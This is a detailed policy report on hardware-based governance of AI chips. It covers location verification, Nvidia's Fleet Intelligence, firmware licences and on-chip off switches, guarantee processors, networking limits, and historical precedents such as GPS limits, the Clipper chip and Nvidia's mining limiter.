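Brass and Aarne worked out an early version of this scheme for AI chips in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) and compared it with two more familiar ways of locating a device. GPS is accurate to within about 100 metres, but its signals may not reach inside a data centre and an owner can fake them cheaply. Nearby phone masts or wifi routers can locate a device to within a few hundred metres, but this method relies on insecure public networks and would typically require an extra antenna. Timed signals are much less precise, with errors of 10 km to 1,000 km, but they are harder to fake and probably need no new hardware.

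Brass and Aarne considered it much harder to find a chip anywhere in the world than to confirm that it was not in a restricted country. They thought chipmakers should probably add the restricted-country check as soon as possible, and estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that worldwide coverage would take 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. About ten servers, enough to cover a few likely smuggling hubs, would cost about $1 million over four years. A 500-server network would cost about as much per year as 350 smuggled GPUs at $36,000 each.

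Engineers have since demonstrated timed replies on H100s, using servers from Google's cloud service instead of building their own. This showed that the method can work with existing chips and servers, but the chips' owner was cooperating, which made the test easy. *AI Compute Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a few exercises that tried the method and identifies frequent false positives as a possible problem.

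Estimated accuracy is lower than the formula alone might suggest. CAIS Action Fund estimates about 50 miles (80 km). CSET estimates about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). To get within 20 miles, a server would have to keep its total timing error below about 0.2 milliseconds. Either level of accuracy would be enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not to reliably distinguish two data centres in the same city.

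Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues also judged timed signals and other checks on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria. Video inspections, inspections by mail, inventory software, GPS and network-based location all failed on security, and some failed on other criteria too. A company's own declaration that no chips are missing, which the Chip Security Act would accept, would probably not meet all four either.

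The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. The researchers still wanted inspectors to follow up on suspicious results, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that timed signals have serious limitations.

### What Nvidia already collects

Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in 2025. Customers can use it for free to map their GPUs worldwide, watch for faults and check cryptographically that nobody has tampered with the chips, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location from communication delays and from telemetry, the readings that servers send about themselves.

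On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. It said that the tool already covered over 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia staff would continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

Nvidia did not give the total number of GPUs in use, so the percentage that the 100,000 represents is unknown. The number is small by industry standards. A fab processing 20,000 wafers a month could produce three times as many Blackwell GPUs every month, and the estimate of smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025 is more than four times the 100,000.

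The announcement also left out a start date, the chip models covered and what happens to a neocloud that refuses. Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell GPUs and the newer Vera Rubin generation. H100s can also sign attestation reports, so this is probably a limit of the tool rather than the older chips. Until Nvidia extends the tool, this part of the check would not cover the H100s and H200s in the Texas smuggling case.

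Nvidia has some ways to persuade customers to accept monitoring. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. But a shell company that plans to resell its GPUs and disappear has no use for partner status. The requirement would catch it only if it posed as a cloud provider to buy the chips, or if Nvidia also applied the rule to distributors and resellers.

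### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review that November that Nvidia representatives had answered technical questions by telling him "yeah, of course we can do this".

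Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the answer because he wants the Act to pass, but he is also a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. Independent experts interviewed for Reuters' *US Lawmaker Targets Nvidia Chip Smuggling* agreed with him that the necessary technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it.

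Other evidence supports Foster. Mulligan reported in May 2025 that Nvidia had acknowledged it could develop a system to transmit limited information about a chip's location. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former Intel firmware engineer, told Mulligan that the necessary update would not be much work. IAPS estimates that it could take as little as six months. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who said that Alphabet used something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft. Eighteen days after Foster's interview, Nvidia announced that it would make its own tool compulsory for some customers.

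The claim that the basic check is "infeasible" is therefore hard to defend. The June 2026 text of the Act also accepts audits and declarations, so companies could comply even if timed signals proved unreliable. The criticism that the check was "untested" was fairer. Alphabet checks chips in its own data centres, and Fleet Intelligence has so far worked mostly with customers who chose to use it, so neither shows how well the method would find chips whose owners are trying to hide them.

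*Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026) reports that GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, which specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology, had endorsed the bill. The companies argued that better verification would increase chip sales and speed up export approvals. They also acknowledged that they would benefit as developers of verification technology.

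### Security and trust

A chip that responds to outside servers might give attackers a new way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy compares the idea to the Clipper chip, which only one commercial phone used, and doubts that location checks would work at scale. In *The Export Control Cascade Part 2: Building an Attack Surface* (2026), the R Street Institute objects that putting the Act into the defence bill has limited debate on the Act.

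Supporters answer that a timed reply reveals very little. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Mulligan that the check would not show what the customer was doing with the chip, or even exactly where the chip was. This is true of the signed number itself, so the comparison with Clipper is weak, because Clipper gave the government a way to read private messages. But the firmware that handles the challenge, like any firmware, could have flaws. Designers could reduce the risk by reusing the attestation functions already in H100 and later GPUs instead of adding a separate channel.

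Burga's answer applies less well to a tool like Fleet Intelligence, which collects telemetry as well as delay measurements. A foreign company might accept a check that reveals only roughly where its chips are, but object to regularly sending data about its servers to an American supplier.

The Chinese government has already raised this kind of concern. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the country's internet regulator on alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20. Elsewhere, one seller's comments suggest that companies will put up with checks that help them get chips, though this is only one seller's view. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with a Malaysian branch, told Martin that the new American export rules had put honest customers in Malaysia, who had already passed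 screening, through another layer of compliance. He did not yet know whether business would slow down. He said his company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped to get approval.

An owner with physical access to a chip might also try to defeat the check, for example by extracting the chip's private key and using it to answer from an approved location. Petrie considers this difficult because the key is very small and inside the die, though he does not rule it out. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising a GPU by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but a regulator would need it to work on hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips.

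Even an accurate and secure location check cannot identify who is renting a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises the same objection. If location checks made smuggling harder, Chinese developers would have more reason to rent chips instead, and BIS would depend more on its remote-access rule.

### What a missing reply proves

A fast, correctly signed reply is strong evidence that a chip is close to the server, provided nobody has copied its key. A missing reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is. The chip might be in China, but it might also be broken, switched off, in storage or behind a new firewall. A GPU normally reaches the internet through the server it is installed in, so a fault in that server could also prevent a reply.

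Suppose a regulator checks 100,000 chips every week. Smugglers have taken 1,000 of them, and none of those reply. Of the 99,000 that are where they should be, 2% fail to reply for ordinary reasons. In total, 2,980 chips fail to reply, and only about a third of them have been smuggled.

The results would be more useful if the regulator looked at groups of chips. If every GPU that one reseller sold stopped responding in the same week, separate hardware faults would be a very unlikely explanation. A network change at one data centre could still be the cause, but the regulator could check that with a phone call or a visit. A central register would let the regulator see which unresponsive chips had passed through the same company.

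A slow reply shows that the chip is working but locates it only roughly. Owners can delay a signal but cannot make it travel faster than light, so they can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. A reply that takes 60 milliseconds to reach Singapore, after subtracting t, puts the chip within 9,000 km, an area that includes both Shenzhen and Sydney. Mulligan notes that a deliberately slowed reply would produce such a wide range of possible locations that it would look suspicious.

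The GPUs smuggled in 2024 and 2025 will probably never get the firmware needed for location checks, so a regulator should not count them as newly missing when they don't respond.

BIS has few inspectors, so it would have to decide which unresponsive chips to look for first. It could reasonably base that decision on the number of chips, the buyer's history and the distance from China. An inspector at the site could then test whether each machine produces a signed reply on the spot, which a dummy server could not do.

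## Licences, meters and off switches built into chips

A location check can show that a chip has probably gone missing, but the chip keeps working wherever it is. Under offline licensing, a smuggled chip would soon become nearly useless if the smuggler could not renew its licence. Related proposals would meter how much computation a chip performs or limit how many chips can work together. All of these measures give the owner a much stronger reason to attack the chip than a location check does.

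### How a chip uses up and renews a licence

The simplest design needs only new firmware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a licence as a small file containing a chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's work. A regulator signs the file, and the chip then follows four steps:

1. After secure boot, the chip looks in its memory for an unused licence. If it finds none, it requests one and does no other work.
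2. It checks that the regulator signed the licence, that the ID matches its own, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It permanently records the licence number and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. Each clock cycle reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 running at about 1.8 billion cycles a second would use that up in a little over six days.

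The regulator never has to contact the chip, so an owner whose chips have no internet connection could email the chips' IDs to the regulator and load the licences by hand. To shut down a chip, the regulator stops issuing licences for it, but the chip keeps running until it has used up its allowance and any licences the owner has saved. Petrie suggests making owners prove, through attestation, that they have used their old licences before they get new ones.

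Step 3 could limit how often licences expire, because a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses for recording used licences. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years with weekly licences and about eight years with monthly ones. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number each time it needed a licence, and the regulator could sign a licence valid only for that number.

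A chip could slow down rather than stop when its licence expires. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND described a version in which performance falls to 1% of normal, according to Ansari. A smuggler with 10,000 GPUs whose licences had expired would then have the computing power of 100 licensed ones. The RAND researchers compared their scheme to Intel On Demand, which charged customers to unlock functions in server processors they had already bought. 3DTested's *Intel quietly shelved the contentious "pay as you go" chip licensing program* reports that Intel has been phasing out On Demand.

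Petrie estimated in April 2024 that engineers could build a basic version of the firmware update in three months and a sturdier one in six, and that it could reach chips within about a year. The H100 appears to have the necessary security functions. He suggests requiring owners of older chips to install the update if they want to buy more chips or keep their warranty. However, a single firmware check protects the whole chip, and an attacker with the right equipment might get past it.

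### What a meter can count

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them, and because a chip with several clocks could detect tampering by comparing the clocks. A cycle count measures how long a chip runs, not how much arithmetic it does. This is enough for an off switch but too crude for rules about the size of a training run, such as the extra duties the EU's AI Act puts on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

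A more detailed meter could measure how often a chip uses its arithmetic circuits, how much data it moves to memory or other chips, or how much energy it consumes. O'Gara and colleagues suggest tracking several of these at once, since an owner would then have to falsify all of them consistently.

However, one chip's meter cannot show the size of a training run. A developer using 100,000 H100s, each doing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, in about 29 days. Each chip's meter would show only 10²¹. An auditor would need signed readings from all the chips and a way to confirm that none were missing. If the developer left out 90,000 of them, the total would appear to be just 10²⁵.

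Even an accurate total of training computation becomes less informative as training methods improve, because developers can get the same abilities from less computation. They can also train a large model privately and use its outputs to teach a smaller one, which is called distillation. If a regulator counted only the smaller model's training, that model could fall below the threshold. A regulator would therefore have to revise its thresholds regularly and test what models can do.

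### Security blocks across the die

Petrie's later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a stronger off switch with thousands of separate licence checks instead of one. Each check sits in a small security block that also does an essential job, such as adding numbers or directing data across the chip. Without a licence, the block stops doing that job and the chip's results become useless. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

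Each block has its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, and the owner passes it to the licensing authority, which signs a licence for that number alone. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance. Every operation then lowers the allowance by one.

The owner cannot reuse an old licence, because the next random number will be different. The block contains only the authority's public key, so nobody can extract a secret from it and use that to forge licences. The masks fix the key in the circuit, which protects it from alteration but makes it hard to replace. The paper suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen signing key would not unlock every batch. Each new key would require at least one new mask.

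The estimate that 10,000 blocks would take up only half a percent of an H100 is based on the size of the circuit that checks signatures. That circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The paper rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million transistors.

But 40,000 transistors per block may be too few. Ansari considers the number tight once designers add protection against attackers who disturb the circuits or study their power consumption. If that protection tripled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would still need only 1.5% of the H100's transistors. The design work is a bigger obstacle than the space, because engineers would have to place the blocks where they did not slow the chip, then show that no useful calculation could bypass them.

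Renewing the licences would also be a large job. If each block needed two new licences a day, a cluster of 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 2 billion a day, or about 23,000 a second. Servers could produce signatures at that rate, but the licensing authority would have to do so without exposing its private keys.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a guarantee processor, a small computer between the AI chip and the outside world. It could check licences, count operations and sign a statement that a model's training stayed below a limit, without revealing anything else about the model. Guarantee processors on different chips could also identify one another and combine their counts, which would help an auditor measure a training run spread across thousands of chips.

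The processor could be much slower than the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that it should be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units in a Blackwell chip. It could then spot-check the chip's calculations with about 0.5% of the chip's computing power.

Putting the processor on the AI chip's die would give it the best access and make it hardest to remove, but only the chip's designer could do that. A quicker option is to build it into the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Data-centre owners can replace these cards, and Amazon already uses its own in Nvidia's rack systems. A government could therefore require the companies that build or run servers to install a card containing the processor, even if Nvidia did not redesign its GPUs.

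Traffic that stayed on the NVLink connections between GPUs would not pass through a network card. The card could potentially read the GPUs' memory instead, but Nvidia's confidential mode blocked this when Petrie and Aarne wrote, so they thought Nvidia might have to change that mode. They also note that makers of high-bandwidth memory are trying to add processors to their products. These processors could also run the checks, which would let a government seek the feature from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron.

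The enclosure has to stop the owner from removing or bypassing the guarantee processor. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one detects an intrusion and erases the chip's keys, and it could also blow fuses to disable the chip permanently.

Similar enclosures already protect small security processors. Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the highest rating under the relevant US government standard, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM device. AI chips are harder to enclose because they produce a lot of heat and fail often enough that technicians need access to them.

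False alarms could also be expensive. If each enclosure destroyed its chip by mistake once every 100 years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 a year. Erasing only the keys would be cheaper if a trusted technician could restore them.

### What each design needs from manufacturers

The cheapest design reuses the H100's existing counters, which track arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. A licence could set a limit on any of these, and firmware could slow the chip when it reached that limit. A determined owner might tamper with the counters, however.

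The table compares the work each design would require. Some entries are inferences from how companies make chips today.

| Design | Chip designer | Fab | Packager or server maker | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing counters and a firmware licence | Writes and signs the firmware | Nothing new | Nothing new | Yes, if the owner installs the update |
| Security blocks | Redesigns the chip to include thousands of blocks | Makes new masks for its existing process | Nothing new for the main version | No |
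| Guarantee processor on the die or board | Gives it access to the chip's data | Makes new masks if it is on the die | Adds the enclosure and, if separate, the processor | No |
| Guarantee processor in a network card | May have to allow access to memory | Makes a separate, simpler chip | Replaces the card and adds an enclosure | Yes, with physical access |

None of these designs needs a new manufacturing process, but they give outsiders different things to inspect. For the security blocks, auditors would have to examine the chip's full layout and take apart a sample of finished chips to check that they matched it. A separate guarantee processor would be easier to audit because it is small and its designers could publish the plans without revealing Nvidia's. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority when they disagree. A government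 that distrusted American chipmakers might find that more reassuring than a block inside an American GPU.

### How close the designs are to use

Ansari rated the features on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels, an engineering measure of how developed a technology is. "Currently deployable" features exist as a functional prototype or a production system. "Near-term" features need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built.

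| Feature | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Location checks using timed signals | Near-term |
| Licensing built on existing attestation | Near-term |
| Licensing that can resist a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor | Requires R&D |
| Security blocks used as an off switch | Requires R&D |
| Limits on cluster size outside the chip | Near-term |
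| Networking limits built into the chip | Speculative |

Ansari based these ratings on research published from 2022 to 2026 and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. He did not test any hardware, so the ratings would miss unpublished work at Nvidia or another designer. The ratings are compatible with Petrie's estimate of six months for a firmware licence, because Petrie's design mainly has to work against owners who cannot carry out difficult physical attacks on thousands of chips.

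Parts of these designs already exist. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors a chip's power consumption in detail. An owner would find it hard to falsify these readings without altering the hardware, but power measurements alone cannot enforce a licence. Nvidia's confidential mode gives developers some of the encryption and attestation they would need to make claims about a training run, but it can link only eight chips, and the largest runs use thousands of times as many. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that most hardware does not yet have full governance functions and that confidential computing is practical mainly for smaller models.

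CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne and two colleagues, estimates that developing the missing parts could take 18 months to four years, mostly to make the hardware secure enough. Ansari credits the same researchers with an estimate of four more years for the chips to spread, bringing the total to between five and a half and eight years.

Petrie and Aarne reached a similar but wider range. They allow one to four years to add a guarantee processor to all leading chip designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for training the most advanced models. If designers started in December 2026, the process would finish between about August 2030 and late 2034. Owners could still use the older chips for less demanding projects after that.

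The second stage depends on how fast the world adds computing power. Coverage is the share of that power that comes from chips with a given feature. If total computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the feature, coverage would reach 50% after one year and 94% after four. If the total grew by only 50% a year, coverage after four years would be about 80%. These figures assume that every chip designer in every country takes part.

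Governments can start before the final version is ready. CNAS recommends starting with firmware licences on chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling, then making the hardware tamper-evident, and later hardening it further. Petrie's firmware and hardware licences could use the same file format and approval process, so early work on issuing licences would still be useful. CNAS also proposes that the Commerce Department encourage designers by promising better access to export markets for chips with specified security features. This would suit Nvidia better than a mandate that added costs without allowing it to sell more chips.

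### Networking limits and distributed training

Another way to restrict training is to limit the connections between chips. Engineers could assemble a fixed group, or pod, whose chips exchange data quickly with one another but slowly with anything outside. A more flexible version would cap how many others each chip could communicate with, and a regulator could raise or lower the cap. This would make it easier to replace broken chips, but attackers could also target the messages that change the cap.

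*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a pod of 128 chips whose outside connection would be fast enough to deliver a model's answers to users but too slow for training with other pods. This works because text takes up little data. A pod producing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at four bytes each, would send out only 0.4 megabytes a second.

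During training, by contrast, chips must share updates to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An update to a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is 2 terabytes. A pod that can send a total of 1 gigabyte a second to the outside would need 33 minutes to send it. Ordinary training methods exchange updates far more often than that, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

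Newer methods reduce the waiting by letting each group of chips work alone for longer between updates. The chips that trained the model INTELLECT-1 this way needed to exchange updates only once every 38 minutes. On that schedule, even the trillion-parameter pod could finish sending one update before the next was due. Ansari reports that startups have used such methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is less clear whether distributed training can produce models that match the most advanced ones, which are much larger.

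The effect of a limit therefore depends on what it applies to and how low it is. Ansari describes a proposal, which began with a BIS request for comments, to keep communication outside a pod below 1 gigabyte a second. If the limit applied to each chip instead of the whole pod, 128 chips could together send up to 128 gigabytes a second and share the 2-terabyte update in about 16 seconds. A much lower limit would be harder to get around but could interfere with ordinary scientific computing. Ansari found no study that worked out what the limit should be.

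Networking limits may also be easier to defeat than licences. An attacker might be able to join separate pods by compromising a few devices and using them as a bridge, but to run 10,000 chips without licences, they would have to defeat the check on every chip. O'Gara and colleagues expect advances in distributed training to weaken limits on cluster size but to have less effect on licences and location checks, which apply to each chip wherever it is.

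### Whether the chips can resist their owners

Chipmakers designed most of today's security functions to protect a customer's data from other people. A governance feature has to withstand attacks from the customer, who has the chip and can take as long as necessary.

How strong a chip's protection needs to be depends on the attacker. Ansari distinguishes companies trying to avoid a rule, well-funded groups with specialised equipment, and states with laboratories that can examine and alter individual circuits. Signed firmware and secure boot would stop most of the companies. The well-funded groups might get past a firmware check, and a state could probably defeat almost any protection on a single chip. But altering thousands of chips one at a time would be slow and expensive, so a state would gain more by planting a flaw in every chip during design or manufacturing.

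For international agreements, Ansari proposes a standard similar to the one nuclear inspectors use: a government might succeed in tampering, but it should leave evidence that inspectors can find. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of opening every machine. If an owner had tampered with 1% of a large cluster's chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. They would still need access to the data centre and a reliable way to recognise tampering.

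### Who could switch the chips off

The political objection is harder to answer with better engineering. A government that controls the licences for another country's chips could shut down that country's data centres by refusing to renew the licences. Chip buyers might reasonably fear that Washington would use this power in a trade dispute unrelated to AI safety. Officials could also favour large companies over smaller competitors, or cut off researchers they disliked.

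*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". One safeguard is to require several governments to approve any change to the rules. Another is to use guarantee processors only to verify claims, with no power to stop the chip. The design also keeps the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

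These safeguards would help, but the proposal's update requirement could undo them. To keep the security software current, the guarantee processor might block a chip that had not installed an update for, say, three months. Whoever signed the updates could then disable the chips by withholding new ones, even if the system was officially only for verification. A buyer would therefore want to know who controls the updates as well as who issues the licences.

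Privacy is easier to protect. To extend a firmware licence, the regulator needs to know only which chip the licence covers, and the chip does not have to reveal its owner's data or send regular reports. A regulator could still demand information about the owner's work before issuing a licence, so the law would need to limit what the regulator could ask for.

The pending Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, which critics feared attackers might exploit. An expiring licence carries less risk of a sudden shutdown, because a chip cut off from the network would keep running until its licence ran out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends licences that last for days, which would give owners time to get a renewal by satellite or on a storage device. It also recommends keeping copies of the signing keys in several places, since destroying every copy would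 permanently disable the chips. Longer licences would better protect owners from attacks and political pressure, but a regulator would have to wait longer to stop a dangerous training run.

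## Earlier restrictions built into chips

Governments and companies have built restrictions into chips before, with mixed results. Civilian satellite-navigation receivers have had speed and altitude limits for more than 30 years. A US encryption chip with government-held keys failed within about five years. Cryptocurrency miners took 15 months to defeat a limit that Nvidia had put on its graphics cards.

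### Speed and altitude limits in navigation receivers

A satellite-navigation receiver, such as the GPS chip in a phone, works out its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. The same chip could help guide a missile, so the United States put some receivers on its Munitions List, which covers weapons technology that generally needs a State Department licence for export. The entry covered any GPS receiver designed to work above 60,000 feet (about 18 km) and at 1,000 knots (about 515 metres per second) or more.

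Manufacturers limited their GPS receivers even though no law required it, because export rules would have treated every foreign sale of an unlimited receiver as an arms sale. The limits were easy to add because a receiver already calculates its height and speed. The firmware only has to compare these with the thresholds and stop reporting positions when the values are too high. Engineers often call these restrictions "CoCom limits", after the Cold War export control group.

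The thresholds separate airliners from ballistic missiles by a wide margin. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres per second and 12 km. Without air resistance or the Earth's curvature, a missile launched at 45 degrees would travel v²/g, where v is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. To reach a target 300 km away, it would need a speed of about 1,700 metres per second and would climb to 75 km. Cruise missiles and most drones stay below both thresholds, so the limits don't stop them from using an ordinary receiver.

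Companies in many countries make these chips, but a buyer could not avoid the limits just by choosing a foreign brand, because the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of governments that coordinate their controls on missile exports, adopted similar thresholds. Satellite builders can get receivers without the limits under licence. Anyone with enough skill can also process the raw radio signals in open-source software, which has no limits unless its developers add them. A state with a serious missile programme could do that too, so the limits make its work harder but do not prevent it.

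The American rule applied to receivers that could exceed both the speed and altitude thresholds at once, but some manufacturers made chips that stop working when they pass either one. Weather balloons rise slowly to 30 km or more, so people who launch them have to check which kind of chip they are buying. Few other customers notice the limits, and the chip can apply them without a licence, a server or anyone's permission. Export rules still use a speed threshold, which is now 600 metres per second for airborne receivers.

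### The Clipper chip

AT&T announced a device in 1992 that encrypted telephone calls, and the US government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and designs codes for the government, developed a replacement chip called Clipper. Blaze, who worked at AT&T's research laboratory at the time, writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the company agreed to use Clipper and recalled the original model.

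Each Clipper chip had its own permanent key. The government split this key in half and gave each half to a different agency, a method called key escrow. When a call began, the chip sent its serial number and an encrypted copy of the temporary key for that call. Police with a court order could record the call, use the serial number to request both halves of the chip's key, and recover the temporary key and the conversation.

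The chip came from an even narrower supply chain than today's AI chips. In answers to a privacy group in July 1993, White House official John Podesta wrote that a California company, Mykotronx, had designed the circuit and would write the keys into the chips. Another, VLSI Technology, manufactured the chips because it could make them hard to reverse-engineer.

Controlling the supply did not create demand, however, and the government had decided not to make Clipper compulsory. The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) told the attorney general only to "request" that manufacturers install it. The government hoped to spread the chip in two other ways:

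- It would buy the devices itself. Sessions (1993), in *Clipper Encryption*, a memo from the director of the FBI, planned to spend about $9 million on 9,000 of AT&T's phone devices, probably using assets seized from criminals. Podesta argued that private buyers had often adopted products developed for the government.
- It would make Clipper products easier to export. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) promised procedures for selling them to most countries, while the most sophisticated encryption without escrow stayed under tight control.

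Clipper also offered strong protection against everyone except the government. Its keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 for DES, the usual standard, so an attacker checking every possible key would have to try about 16 million times as many.

In 1994 Blaze found a way around the escrow while testing a related device that the NSA had given him. The receiving chip would decrypt a call only if the access data sent with it passed a validity check, but the check was so short that a user could get fake data past it by trial and error. Two people could therefore use Clipper's strong encryption while sending access data that was useless to the police. The New York Times reported the flaw on its front page.

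The flaw was embarrassing, but it probably did not end the policy, which continued for another three years. Blaze himself thinks that key escrow would have failed anyway. Clipper required a special chip, while software could already encrypt messages at almost no extra cost. Americans were also free to use any other product. In 1993, a software industry group counted 143 foreign and 133 American encryption products. Podesta acknowledged that people trying to avoid wiretaps could buy something else or encrypt their messages twice.

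For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute. They concluded that the decisive factor was the technology industry's warning that it would lose foreign customers. One interviewee, the NSA's Richard George, disagreed and gave more weight to court rulings and public anger about privacy. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, said that nobody had looked closely at the industry's claim. He suggested that American companies might have been able to sell the products in Turkey if Turkish authorities had held the keys. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what persuaded officials than of how many customers would have left.

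Before giving up, the government tried a bargain that resembles some current proposals for AI chips. From October 1996 it offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption, up from 40-bit, for two years if they committed to building products with recoverable keys. Licences lasted six months, and companies that made no progress could lose them. More than 50 companies joined an alliance to develop such products, but Jarvis and Martin doubt that all of them meant to deliver. One founding member, Jim Bidzos of the encryption company RSADSI, attacked the idea in the New York Times less than a year later.

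In 1997 the European Commission rejected key escrow, and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, declined to support it. That ended any prospect of a worldwide system, and the United States dropped the policy around the end of the year. It had greatly loosened its export rules for encryption by the end of the decade. NIST did not withdraw the official Clipper standard, the *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), until 2015, when it declared the standard obsolete, according to a notice on the document.

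### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia restricted its own products in 2021, without pressure from any government. Miners were buying large numbers of its gaming cards to earn Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid people for doing huge numbers of calculations. In February, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that software for the new RTX 3060 would recognise Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. The company also began selling separate cards for miners, so the restriction helped it divide its customers into two markets.

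Samsung manufactured the GPUs, but Nvidia's driver enforced the mining limit, together with the chip and the card's firmware. The card accepted only drivers that Nvidia had signed. This protection failed within three weeks. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) describes how Nvidia mistakenly released a test driver for developers that left out part of the limiter. The cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it, and it had no expiry date, so miners could keep using it after Nvidia withdrew it. Some other checks still worked, and the driver ran only on Windows, while most large mining operations used Linux.

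In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to three more models. Wuebbling promised in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that new cards would carry a "Lite Hash Rate" label and that cards already sold would keep their full speed. Miners could still buy unrestricted cards second-hand or choose AMD cards instead.

Miners also had a good reason to attack the new restrictions. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 could earn about $5 a day, enough to cover its official price of $329 in a little over two months. If the limiter halved that income, a miner with 1,000 cards could gain about $2,500 a day by defeating it.

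Programmers first recovered about 70% of normal mining speed. Others mined Ethereum at the reduced speed and used the rest of the card to mine a different currency, which the limiter did not recognise. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on nearly all the affected models, except two with a newer version of the limiter. *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports a test in which one card's speed rose from 77 million calculations a second to almost 110 million.

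Ethereum stopped using miners on 15 September 2022. About a month later Nvidia removed the limiter from its drivers, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022). The company no longer had a commercial reason to keep it, and no law required it to.

### Intel's paid processor features

Intel On Demand, the pay-to-unlock programme that RAND's researchers compared to offline licensing, covered two generations of Intel's Xeon server processors. According to TechSpot, the locked functions included circuits for moving and analysing data and a security feature that isolates sensitive programs. Customers could use the rest of the processor without buying a licence.

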